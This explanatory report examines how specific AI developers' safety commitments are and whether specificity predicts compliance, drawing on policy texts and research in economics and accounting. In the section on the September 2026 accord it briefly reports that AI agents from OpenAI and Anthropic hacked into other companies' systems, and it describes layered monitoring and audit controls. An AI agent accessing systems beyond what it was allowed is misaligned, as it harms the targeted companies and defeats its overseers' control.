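# How specific AI developers' public commitments are, and whether specificity predicts compliance

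## What have AI developers promised, and what makes a promise specific?

AI developers are the companies that train and release advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Since 2023, many of them have made public safety promises, which include testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft, publishing the findings and, in the most demanding cases, withholding a model they cannot make safe. Most of these promises were voluntary at first. Some specify an act and a date, while others state an intention so broad that almost any conduct would satisfy it.

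A commitment is a public statement in which a company binds itself to take or refrain from some future action. It is specific to the extent that it states who will do what, when, under which conditions and on what evidence. Researchers in accounting, finance and climate policy have spent decades scoring company text for similar qualities and testing whether the scores predict what the companies later do. Whether a score measures specificity is a separate question from whether specificity predicts conduct.

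### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September. The White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments*, groups the commitments under safety, security and trust.

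The safety commitments cover red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find out how it fails or what harm it could do, and sharing information about risks with governments and other companies. The security commitments are to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The trust commitments cover tools for recognising AI-generated audio and images, public reports on each significant new model, research on societal risks such as bias, and using AI on problems like climate change and cancer.

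None of the eight commitments includes a date. The closest is the commitment on AI-generated content, which covers systems that a company introduces after it has developed its watermarking method, so the company itself determines when the commitment takes effect. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the company's own current best. The July version set the threshold at the frontier of the whole industry and named GPT-4 and Claude 2 as reference points. Companies intend the list to stay in effect until regulations cover "substantially the same issues", but it includes no test for when that has happened.

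### Seoul and the safety frameworks

The British and South Korean governments announced the next set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at the outset, including Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the following summit, which France hosted in February 2025, but not all of them met that deadline.

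A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. The Seoul text requires each framework to set thresholds, the levels at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. The framework must also explain how the company will keep risks below those levels and what it will do if a model crosses one. Under the firmest provision, signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot bring the risk below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it explains the change in public.

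Three developers already had such a policy. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, published its Frontier Safety Framework a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI followed around the time of the French summit. Several outside groups now compare and grade these policies.

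The frameworks all contain conditional commitments, which are promises that apply only once a stated trigger occurs. In its October 2024 version, for example, Anthropic promised to apply a stricter tier of security and release safeguards if a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Until a model reaches that point, the promise requires only that the company check for it, so judging whether Anthropic kept the promise means first finding out whether any model has. Developers also revise these documents, so any judgement about compliance has to start from the version in force at the time.

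### Where a framework is a legal matter

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and follow it. The Act applies in full to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and their reasons for the change. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

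SB 53 lists the topics a developer's framework must address, such as thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the protection of model weights, but the developer decides how specific to be on each. A promise that began as voluntary can now be legally binding, at whatever level of detail the company chose.

The European Union gets a similar result through a voluntary code. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. A company that signs the safety and security chapter, and whose models the Act classes as having "systemic risk", must write a framework and give it to the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the Act for such models. The public may see only a summary, and only where publishing one helps to assess or reduce the risks. Meta declined to sign the Code, and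 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a new voluntary accord at the White House. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, name the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and note that "super intelligence" in the accord's title means AI in general. Stan (2026) reported in *‘This is a start’* that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although they attended the lunch at which the chief executives agreed the accord. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the administration was under growing scrutiny at the time, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

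The text reflects that history in its four "layers of controls and audits". First, each company is to run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. These controls are also to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again. Fourth, an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

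Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but it is not legally binding. The signed text was one page long and had no penalties or timeline. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the text acknowledged that lawmakers might one day turn the four steps into law, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to update their standards.

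The dates came nine weeks later. On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force met the signatories, and the White House then published a set of deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed five. By 31 December 2026 each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety;
- hire an external auditor;
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.

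By 31 January 2027 each is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place;
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

As of 6 December, neither deadline had passed, the pledges were still voluntary, and the auditors had no set date for finishing their work. The two deadlines come from a White House statement posted on X, not from the accord that the chief executives signed.

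### Seven questions to put to a promise

Two readers may mean different things when they call a commitment vague or precise. The checklist below makes that judgement easier to repeat. It is new to this report and based on the definition of specificity above. Nobody has tested it against companies' conduct.

1. Who acts? A company, a named body inside it, or an outside party.
2. What do they do? An act that an observer could recognise, as opposed to an attitude or a direction of effort.
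3. What triggers the duty? An event such as a new release, a test result or an incident.
4. What threshold applies? The level at which the trigger counts as met, or which the action must reach to be enough.
5. By when? A date, or an interval after the trigger.
6. What evidence would show that they did it? A publication, a record or an outside report that the commitment itself calls for.
7. What exceptions does the wording allow?

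A commitment settles a question when two careful readers, using only the text, would give the same answer. Some questions don't apply to every commitment. For example, a promise that holds at all times needs no trigger. The checklist also fits a single promise better than a whole document, since a safety framework mixes commitments with definitions, descriptions of current practice and statements of hope.

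The table applies the questions to a vague commitment and a precise one. In the vague one, a sentence from the seventh of the 2023 White House commitments, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to several other aims. The precise one is the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework.

| Question | Societal-risk commitment, 2023 | Promise to publish a framework, 2024 |
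|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | Each signatory | Each signatory |
| What do they do? | Empower teams, advance research and privacy, protect children, manage risks | Publish a safety framework focused on severe risks |
| What triggers the duty? | Does not arise | Does not arise |
| What threshold applies? | None | No quality bar, but the text lists what a framework must contain |
| By when? | No date | By the AI summit in France |
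| What evidence? | None | The published document |
| What exceptions? | None stated | None for publishing; a company may keep some details of how it carries the framework out private |

The two promises differ most in the act, the date and the evidence. Nobody could name a day on which a company had failed to "advance privacy", but anyone could check online on the day of the French summit which signatories had published something. Even a short, empty framework would meet that deadline, so judging compliance with the more precise promise also requires checking the framework against the list of contents.

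The auditor pledge in the 2026 accord is partly specific. In September it had an actor and a fairly clear act, and in December it gained a date. It still has no stated evidence, because the published terms do not require a company to name its auditor or release the findings. It also has no threshold for the audit's depth. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on 30 December for a narrow review that ends in 2028.

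### What specificity is not

Specificity is easily mistaken for four other qualities, and a method that scores text can pick up one of them by accident.

Strength is how firmly a commitment binds a company. For example, "will" is stronger than "may consider". The pledge on board committees names the body, its task and a date, 31 January 2027. But in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies only "will aim" to meet it, so a company that tried and failed would still have kept its promise. Strength can also vary within one promise. In the 2023 text, companies "commit to publish reports" on significant new models, but the reports only "should include" the safety evaluations.

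An ambitious promise can still be vague. The eighth commitment of 2023 was to develop and deploy AI "to help address society's greatest challenges", and one modest research grant on cancer detection might satisfy it. A promise to hire an auditor is far less ambitious but much more specific. A specificity score should therefore leave out ambition, meaning how much a company would have to change or achieve.

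Researchers usually estimate a text's readability from the length of its sentences and words. The twelve-word promise about society's challenges is easy to read. A 38-word sentence in the same 2023 document is harder to read, but the qualifications that make it long also make it more specific. It excludes some audio and images, such as the default voices of AI assistants, from the rule on AI-generated content.

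Finally, promises differ in how easily outsiders can verify them. In 2023 companies promised to limit access to unreleased model weights to people "whose job function requires it". That rule is fairly exact, but no outsider can see the access list. The commitment to reward people who report flaws is looser, because any bounty, contest or prize will do and the text sets neither a sum nor a date, yet outsiders can often check it quickly on the company's website. Compliance means doing what was promised, whether or not outsiders can see it, while recorded compliance is what outside scorers conclude from the evidence they have. A company that guarded its weights perfectly but never ran a bounty programme could therefore score worse than one that ran a programme but guarded its weights poorly.

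## Why might a specific promise be kept more often, or less often?

If AI developers keep their precise promises more often than their vague ones, it might be because precise promises come from companies that already intend to act and would have done so anyway. Alternatively, the exact wording might change what a company does. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), an analysis of how the United States might reassure its adversaries about powerful AI, draws a similar distinction for states. A government can convey information about what it already wants, or it can change its own incentives so that breaking the pledge becomes unattractive or even impossible.

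There are also reasons to expect companies to break precise promises more often than vague ones.

### Selection: promising what the company already plans to do

A developer that already brings in outside testers before each release can promise them twenty days with every new model without changing what it does. One that hasn't decided whether it wants outside testers would risk breaking that promise, so it writes that it values external input. If companies choose their wording this way, specific promises will be kept more often even if the wording itself has no effect on compliance.

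*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives a formal economic model of why a speaker with something to gain stays vague. It deals with cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send and bind no one. In the model, a sender has information that a receiver lacks, and the receiver makes a decision that affects them both. When the two want different things, the sender reports only the range in which the truth lies. The further apart their interests are, the vaguer the message.

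A worked example shows why. Let *t* be a company's real effort on safety, somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the company knows *t*. The public chooses a level of trust, *a*, and wants it to match the effort, so its loss is (*t* − *a*)². The company wants slightly more trust than it deserves, by an amount *b*, so its loss is (*t* + *b* − *a*)².

Suppose effort and trust are both measured from 0 to 1, and each company wants the public's trust to exceed its real effort by 0.1 (*b* = 0.1). Exact numbers can't work, because if the public believed them, every company would add 0.1 to its own. Two broad messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3", can work. The public responds to each with a trust level in the middle of the range, either 0.15 or 0.65. A company whose real effort is 0.25 wants a trust level of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says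 "below 0.3". *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) notes that the only exaggerations available may be too large to be tempting.

| Gap between interests (*b*) | Most messages that can carry information | Ranges they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | From 0.02 wide at the bottom to 0.26 at the top |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.13; 0.13 to 0.47; 0.47 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0 to 0.3; 0.3 to 1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0 to 1, so the message is empty |

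Each range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*, so modest claims are more precise than boasts. The table shows the most that talk can convey, but there is always another equilibrium in which the public ignores everything the company says. The theorem holds, though Kono and Kandori (2021) had to correct its proof.

Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, report that laboratory experiments support the main prediction that senders convey less as interests diverge. They also report that people are more truthful, and more credulous, than the theory implies. In one experiment, only the sellers knew the quality of an asset, and buyers often believed inflated descriptions and bid too much.

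The model fits corporate promises only loosely, because it concerns a fact the sender already knows, while a promise concerns something the company has yet to do. For statements of intention, Farrell and Rabin therefore also ask whether the speaker wants the listener to believe the message only if it is true, and whether the speaker would have a reason to carry it out if the listener believed it. "I'm going to the second restaurant" passes both tests if the speaker wants company at dinner.

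Competing AI developers could easily have no reason to keep a promise of caution, yet still want their rivals to believe it. Suppose two firms each earn 7 if both take care and 6 if neither does, while a firm that cuts corners alone earns 8 and leaves its careful rival with 5. Each firm does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, and each wants the other to believe it will be careful regardless. Adding a date to the promise wouldn't change those payoffs. If a firm instead prefers caution as long as its rival is cautious too, it has a reason to keep its word once the rival believes it, although it would still like the rival to believe a false promise. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that talk is worthless in that situation, while Farrell and Rabin suspected that it would help a good deal.

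*Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* reports an experiment on whether promises make people trustworthy or only signal that they already are. It used a trust game, in which one player decides whether to rely on another, who can then repay the trust or exploit it. Players who promised to behave well were more likely to do so, even when the experimenters never delivered the message. But when the experimenters ran the game again without letting players make promises, average trustworthiness didn't fall. Promises had gone with good behavior because trustworthy people were more likely to make them, not because promising changed how people behaved. This was a one-off game between individuals, and in other experiments people have kept costly promises, apparently only because they had given their word.

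Scholars of international law have had the same argument about treaties. States mostly comply with the treaties they sign. Von Stein's *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) examined whether the treaty compels them or whether the conditions that led them to sign would have produced the same conduct, using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement as a test case. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), disputed her statistical method and argued that a treaty can both screen for states likely to comply and constrain them once they sign. The same could be true of safety promises.

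If selection explains the whole pattern, a developer's conduct before the promise should predict its conduct afterwards, and the promise's wording should not improve that prediction.

### Accountability: making a breach easier to catch

A specific promise may also be kept more often because people can easily tell when it is broken. If a company misses a deadline, journalists, customers, employees or regulators can criticize or punish it. A company that expects this has a reason to keep the promise even if it has lost interest in it.

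Precision alone isn't enough, though. Outsiders must also be able to see a breach and be willing to punish it, and they can't see breaches of the 2023 promise on access to model weights. The punishment can also be light. Under California's SB 53, the largest penalty for a violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company the Act covers in full, and the bad publicity may well cost more.

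Economic models of communication once assumed either that speakers could lie without penalty or that they could withhold information but not lie about it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models the cases in between, where speakers can lie but face a penalty for doing so. SB 53 put safety frameworks in this middle category by banning false statements about compliance.

In theory, a ban on lying can by itself push sellers to disclose the quality of their goods. Sellers of the best goods benefit from disclosing, so buyers suspect the worst of those who stay silent, which gives the next-best sellers a reason to disclose, and so on. Applied to promises, the argument depends on readers treating vagueness as a bad sign, and the credulous buyers in the laboratory experiments suggest that many don't.

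If precise promises work by making developers more accountable, precision should matter most where outsiders can check compliance. A precise promise about published reports should change conduct more than an equally precise promise about internal access lists. This is hard to test because outside scorers have the least evidence about promises whose compliance they can't observe. Outsiders will also catch more breaches of precise promises because those breaches are easier to recognise, which lowers recorded compliance even if actual compliance is no worse.

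Accountability also affects which companies make precise promises. If breaking one has serious consequences, companies that don't intend to keep it will avoid making it. Without those consequences, an unwilling company can write dates and thresholds as freely as a willing one, so precision is only weak evidence that a company intends to comply.

### Direction: giving people inside the company a target

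A specific promise might be kept more often even if no outsider ever reads it. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham based a theory of motivation on experiments that compared people given a specific, difficult goal with people told to do their best. In their 2002 summary of the field, people with specific, difficult goals did better by 0.42 to 0.80 standard deviations across meta-analyses, which are studies that pool many experiments. At those sizes, the average person with such a goal outperforms about 66% to 79% of people told to do their best.

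This effect is large and well replicated, but it is easy to misapply because the goals in these comparisons were hard as well as specific. Locke and Latham reported that specificity alone mainly narrows the spread of performance, because people no longer differ over what the goal means. An easy, specific goal can produce consistently mediocre work. They also reported that the effect depends on people accepting the goal, being able to reach it and having no conflicting goals. An AI developer that has promised thorough testing and is also racing to release a model does not meet the last condition.

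Still, specific wording could plausibly affect what a developer does. A promise with a date gives a safety team a deadline to plan around and an argument for staff and computing time. If specificity works this way, developers should keep specific promises more often even when nobody outside is watching, which would distinguish this effect from that of outside accountability.

Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argued in *Goals Gone Wild* that specific goals are dangerous because they are powerful. In one experiment they cite, students proofread a paragraph with both grammar and content errors. Those told to do their best were more likely to fix both kinds than those told to fix only one. In another, people with difficult targets for both quantity and quality sacrificed quality. In a third, people with a specific, challenging goal were more likely to misreport their results, especially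 when they had narrowly missed the goal.

Their corporate cases involve more serious harm. Sears set its car-repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour in the early 1990s, and the staff overcharged customers and did unnecessary repairs. Ford wanted a car "under 2000 pounds and under $2,000" on sale in 1970. It met those targets with the Pinto after managers signed off on safety checks that no one had performed, and the car could catch fire on impact.

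A specific goal can also lead people to stop once they reach it. Ordóñez and colleagues cite a study of New York taxi drivers who aimed for a fixed daily income and so went home early on rainy days, when they were earning fastest. A developer that has promised twenty days of outside testing might likewise stop after twenty days, even if it hadn't finished investigating a worrying result. On complex tasks, specific performance goals can lead to worse results than an instruction to "do your best", because people stop trying other methods. This is a concern for AI safety, where nobody yet knows which tests work best.

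Locke and Latham replied in 2009 that the critics had relied on anecdotes, and the critics answered with *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild*. The anecdotes are the weaker part of the case, since Sears and Ford had other problems besides their targets. The proofreading result is harder to dismiss. The experiments suggest that a specific promise improves compliance with its own terms, possibly at the expense of whatever the terms leave out, and a study that measured only compliance would miss any such loss.

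### Why companies might break precise promises more often

A company that promises twenty days of testing can find that a new kind of model needs sixty, or that a better method takes three. It must then either do something pointless to keep the promise or break it. A company that promised "appropriate testing" could change its testing without breaking its promise.

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't settle what should happen in every circumstance, and nearly all contracts are incomplete. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that it then matters who has the right to decide what the contract leaves open. With a voluntary safety promise, the company usually has that right. It also has no other party to renegotiate with when a precise term stops making sense, so it rewrites the promise alone, as the Seoul commitments allow. Precise frameworks should therefore need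 more revisions than vague ones, and an outsider who holds companies to old versions will find more breaches of the precise ones.

Lawyers call a specific requirement, such as "publish within 30 days", a rule, and a vague one, such as "publish promptly", a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but people can more easily find out what they require, so they are more likely to act accordingly. Rules are therefore worth the extra work when the same situation keeps coming up. A standard makes more sense for rare or varied situations, where a rule is likely to cover cases it shouldn't and miss cases it should.

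Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards favours precise promises from AI developers about routine events, such as model releases and safety reports, and looser ones about rare events, such as the discovery that a model has an unexpected and dangerous ability. But the comparison assumes that somebody will eventually decide what a standard requires. When a voluntary commitment calls for action "as appropriate", there is no court to decide what that means, and the company that wrote the phrase also interprets it.

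Legal risk and competition also discourage developers from making precise promises. Where the law obliges a developer to follow its own framework, as SB 53 does, every exact sentence is a possible violation, so a cautious legal department will prefer "generally" to "always". Precise plans can also help competitors, who might learn when a model is due or which risks a developer is struggling with. Disclosure researchers call this a proprietary cost and have tested for it in company reports. Either concern could lead a sincere company to be vague, which would weaken any link between vagueness and bad intentions.

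### What happens if someone else insists on precision

Selection and accountability call for different policies. A regulator could require every developer to replace its vague promises with precise ones. But if selection explains the link between precision and compliance, a reluctant company would choose the precise promise that was easiest to keep, perhaps one safety meeting a year, and carry on as before. The public would also find it harder to tell willing companies from reluctant ones, because their promises would look much the same.

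Requiring precise statements might even produce more false ones. Blume and colleagues describe an experiment in which one player knew whether the value of contributing to a joint project was low, intermediate or high, and could tell a second player. When only precise messages were available, the informed players often lied in the intermediate case and claimed the value was high. When the experimenters also allowed vague messages, the informed players used them instead.

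If specific promises are kept more often because companies are easier to hold accountable for them, a specific requirement should improve conduct, provided that somebody can check compliance and a breach has consequences. Money spent on auditors and inspectors would then matter as much as the wording. A regulator could also write the rule itself instead of relying on the company's promise.

The best evidence on whether specificity improves compliance would come from companies that made their commitments specific because someone else required it. SB 53 doesn't provide that evidence, since developers still choose how much detail to include. The White House accord comes closer, because the administration published the deadline for hiring auditors only after the six companies had signed. If all six meet the deadline, having a date may have helped. But the companies agreed to the deadline, and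 the political scrutiny they were under might have led them to hire auditors without one.

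## Does hard-to-read reporting foretell worse conduct?

If companies choose their wording to suit what they already know or intend, the wording should help predict what happens next. Accounting researchers have tested this on far more text than AI developers have published about safety. Companies listed in the United States must file an annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which has put filings online since 1994. In 1998 the SEC adopted plain English rules for share prospectuses, partly because companies could hide bad news in vague language. If managers do that, hard-to-read reports should come before disappointing results, and perhaps go along with misconduct.

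### Scoring a sentence by hand

Many of these studies use the Gunning Fog index, which depends only on the length of sentences and words:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The score estimates how many years of education a reader needs to understand the text on first reading. By convention, 12 to 14 is ideal and 18 or above is unreadable. Flesch Reading Ease has similar ingredients, but a higher score means an easier text:

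Flesch = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

"Management expects operating income to improve as new facilities open" is an invented sentence, but typical of annual reports. It has ten words and 22 syllables. Three words, or 30%, have at least three syllables: "management", "operating" and "facilities". The Fog score is therefore 0.4 × (10 + 30) = 16. The Flesch score is 206.835 − 10.15 − 186.12, or about 10.6. Both scores rate the sentence as difficult, though few adults would struggle with it.

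"We expect to earn more as new plants open" means nearly the same thing. It has nine words, 11 syllables and no long words, so its Fog score is 3.6 and its Flesch score is about 94. The rewrite is far more readable but no more specific, since neither sentence gives an amount or a date.

### Annual reports and lasting profits

Early studies of the readability of company reports used small samples and reached conflicting results. Li (2008), in *Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence*, applied the Fog index to a much larger sample, which in the 2006 draft was 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004. Li deleted headings and tables, then scored the remaining text by computer. The average report had a Fog score of 19.4, compared with 15.2 for a month of editorials in The Wall Street Journal. The median score fell just after 1999, perhaps because of the plain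 English rules, but after 2002 it rose above its earlier level.

Companies with lower profits wrote harder-to-read reports, but the difference was tiny. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of profitability lowered the Fog score by about 0.05, while the standard deviation across reports was 1.4. Managers have little to gain from obscuring a bad year with difficult prose, because the profit figures are in the same document.

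Companies might gain more by hiding the fact that a good year won't last. To test this, Li compared each company's profits with those of the following years. Among profitable companies, about five cents less of each extra dollar of profit recurred the next year, and seven cents less the year after, when a report was at the 75th percentile of Fog (20.16) rather than the 25th (18.44). This difference is about as large as the effect of accruals, the gap between reported profit and cash received, which earlier research had linked to short-lived profits.

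Other results fit the theory less well. If companies write harder reports to hide bad news, their reports should also be harder to read when losses are going to last, but Li found no such link. Readability also did not predict share returns over the next four years. Either investors weren't misled or the effect was too small to detect, and Li called the benefit to managers a puzzle. However, the link between hard-to-read reports and short-lived profits was stronger at companies with more unexercised stock options, which give managers a reason to delay bad news. Li cautioned that the study could not prove cause and effect, since bad news may be harder to explain.

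Profits also faded faster at companies that used more future-tense verbs when discussing their results. Li's list of these verbs included both "will" and "might", so the finding doesn't separate firm statements about the future from tentative ones.

### Disputes over the measure

Loughran and McDonald argued in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* (2014) that Fog suits financial text badly. Sentence length is a reasonable sign of difficulty but is hard to measure accurately in these documents. Counting long words is a bigger problem. In *Measuring Firm Complexity* (2023), they note that 10-Ks contain about 48,000 different words of three or more syllables, and that 52 of these make up over a quarter of all uses of such words. The most common are "financial", "company", "interest", "agreement" and "including", which won't confuse anyone reading a 10-K to make an investment. Familiar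 long words are also why the invented sentence about new facilities scored 16.

Loughran and McDonald proposed a cruder measure, the file size of a company's 10-K. After companies filed larger 10-Ks, their share prices swung more, their profits differed more from forecasts and analysts disagreed more. But in their summary of the paper, Loughran and McDonald said they did not expect file size to work well for other kinds of document, such as news articles and press releases.

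Bonsall, Leone and colleagues (2017), in *A plain English measure of financial reporting readability*, objected that much of the variation in file size over time comes from formatting code and embedded PDFs. They proposed the Bog index, which scores features of plain English such as active verbs and few hidden verbs (verbs turned into nouns, as in "make a determination" for "determine"). They tested the index in controlled experiments and against a change in the rules on prospectuses. Li had checked only that the software calculated Fog correctly, and acknowledged that the score might not reflect how well people understood the reports.

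By 2023, Loughran and McDonald had concluded that the Bog index didn't solve the problem either, because 10-Ks hardly differ in style. They also accepted that file size partly reflects how complicated a company is. They listed seven papers published since 2017 that still used Fog or a variant of it.

A newer measure is the share of a report's sentences with at least one word that changes the meaning of the words around it, such as "barely", "cannot" or "although". Anand, Basu and colleagues (2024) used this measure in *The semantic complexity of financial disclosures* and found that higher scores were associated with larger swings in the share price after filing.

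### Hiding bad news or describing a complicated business

Managers may write a difficult report because they have something to hide, or because their business is hard to explain. Li found higher Fog scores at companies that were larger, had more volatile results or had recently made acquisitions. Bloomfield (2008) weighed several explanations for these results in a published discussion of Li's paper. Loughran and McDonald credit Bloomfield with the explanation that companies in trouble write longer reports because they have losses to explain.

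A language barrier can make reporting harder to read. Brochet, Naranjo and Yu (2012), in *Causes and consequences of linguistic complexity in non-U.S. firm conference calls*, studied companies outside the United States that held investor calls in English. Companies from countries with greater language barriers used more complex language on their calls. *The Fog Index in Accounting Research*, a review of the field, finds that researchers have struggled to separate difficult language from other kinds of complexity.

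Another possible explanation is that the Fog score partly reflected whether managers gave figures, which is closer to specificity than readability is. In *Primacy of Numbers*, Siano and Wysocki found that the link between readability and profitability largely disappears once they account for how many numbers managers include when discussing results.

The best evidence of deliberate obscurity comes from Lo, Ramos and Rogo (2017), in *Earnings management and annual report readability*. Earnings management means using the leeway in accounting rules to push reported profit towards a target. The companies most likely to have done this to beat the previous year's profit wrote more complex discussions of their results. If the only factor were that good news is easier to write about, companies that beat the previous year's profit should have written clearer reports.

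In 2018 Bushee, Gow and Taylor tried to measure how much difficult language is obfuscation and how much is information. They used earnings calls, in which managers present the quarter's results and then take questions from financial analysts. Analysts have little reason to be obscure, so their questions give a rough idea of how much technical language the business requires. The study covered 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011, according to Arnold's (2018) summary, *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*.

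A working paper that Bushee later wrote with Huang explains the method. The researchers calculate separate Fog scores for managers and analysts, then use a regression to predict the managers' score from the analysts' score and facts about the company, such as its size, debt and acquisitions. They treat the predicted part as information and the rest as obfuscation. If a manager scores 18 and the regression predicts 16, the obfuscation part is 2.

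Earlier research linked complex language to a wider gap between what managers and investors know. Bushee, Gow and Taylor split the complexity score into two parts and found that obfuscation was associated with a wider gap and information with a narrower one. At the median, obfuscation lowered liquidity, the ease with which investors can trade a company's shares, by as much as 12%. Even at companies doing badly, difficult language usually contained both obfuscation and information.

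In their working paper *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, Bushee and Huang (2024) used the same split to predict later results. Their main tests covered 29,664 calls between 2006 and 2016. More obfuscation predicted lower profit growth the next year, and more information predicted higher growth. Both links weakened over time, and by the third year only obfuscation in managers' prepared remarks still predicted growth. Analysts adjusted their forecasts in response to both signals, while investors reacted immediately to obfuscation but only later to information.

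These findings explain why earlier studies of the raw score found weak or conflicting results. The score combines two parts that have opposite effects. The split between them is imperfect because the leftover part can include anything the regression misses, such as a difficult subject that no analyst asked about or a manager who rambles. Bushee and Huang reduced the problem of rambling managers by comparing each company with itself over time. Written reports are harder to split this way because they have no analysts' questions to serve as a benchmark.

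### Which outcomes resemble keeping a promise?

Much of this research measures how markets respond to text. *Does Readability of Financial Disclosures Affect the Bond Market?*, by Bonsall and Miller, found that after the SEC's push for clearer writing, credit ratings were more favourable, rating agencies disagreed less, and the yields that companies offered were nearly 24% narrower. These results matter to a company, but they depend on what investors and agencies think of it.

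| Type of outcome | What researchers found | How close it is to keeping a promise |
|---|---|---|
| Market reactions | Larger files went with bigger price swings (Loughran and McDonald); obfuscation went with lower liquidity (Arnold) | Not close, because other people's reactions determine it |
| Later performance | Harder reports went with shorter-lived profits (Li); obfuscation went with lower profit growth (Bushee and Huang) | Not close, because a company can do all it promised and still lose money |
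| Misconduct | Companies likely to have managed their earnings wrote more complex discussions (Lo and colleagues) | Closest, because managers choose whether to do it |

Earnings management is often legal, so "misconduct" is a loose label for it. Researchers also have to infer it from a company's accounts. One common method, also used by Bushee and Huang, is to flag companies whose earnings per share rose by between zero and three cents on the previous year. Some of those companies will not have managed their earnings. Ajina, Laouiti and Msolli (2016), in *Guiding through the Fog*, instead used accruals that a statistical model could not explain by the company's business. Among 163 French companies between 2010 and 2013, those with more unexplained accruals also had higher Fog scores.

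Timing is a bigger problem in applying these findings to promises. Managers write the annual report after the year has ended, so a report may be hard to read because they have already manipulated that year's figures. Such a report could help an auditor decide where to look, but it wouldn't predict the manipulation. A promise comes before the conduct, so researchers would have to score the promise first and then check what the company did.

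Earnings guidance, in which managers forecast their own company's profit, is the closest thing to a promise in this research. Bushee and Huang report in a working paper that, among managers who gave guidance, those who obfuscated when answering analysts tended to give less precise forecasts, while those who provided more information gave more precise ones. This doesn't show that managers with vague forecasts are more likely to miss them, and a vague forecast is harder to miss.

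## Do hedged statements foretell worse conduct?

Readability formulas don't measure how firmly a company commits itself. "We may stop" is easy to read but commits the speaker to nothing. Researchers measure firmness by counting hedges, words such as "may" or "possibly" that make a statement weaker or less certain. If companies hedge when they know something is wrong, or when they want room to change course, the counts should predict trouble.

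### Counting hedges

Many of these studies use word lists from *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011). For the uncertainty list, Loughran and McDonald examined every word that appeared in at least 5% of the 10-Ks filed between 1994 and 2008 and judged how companies were most likely to use it. For the modal lists, they extended the categories in a textbook on academic writing. These lists include modal verbs, which express possibility ("might") or necessity ("must"), and other words that convey a level of confidence.

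| List | Words in 2011 | Examples | Average share of the words in a 10-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 285 | approximate, contingency, depend, fluctuate | 1.20% |
| Weak modal | 27 | could, depending, might, possibly | 0.43% |
| Strong modal | 19 | always, highest, must, will | 0.26% |

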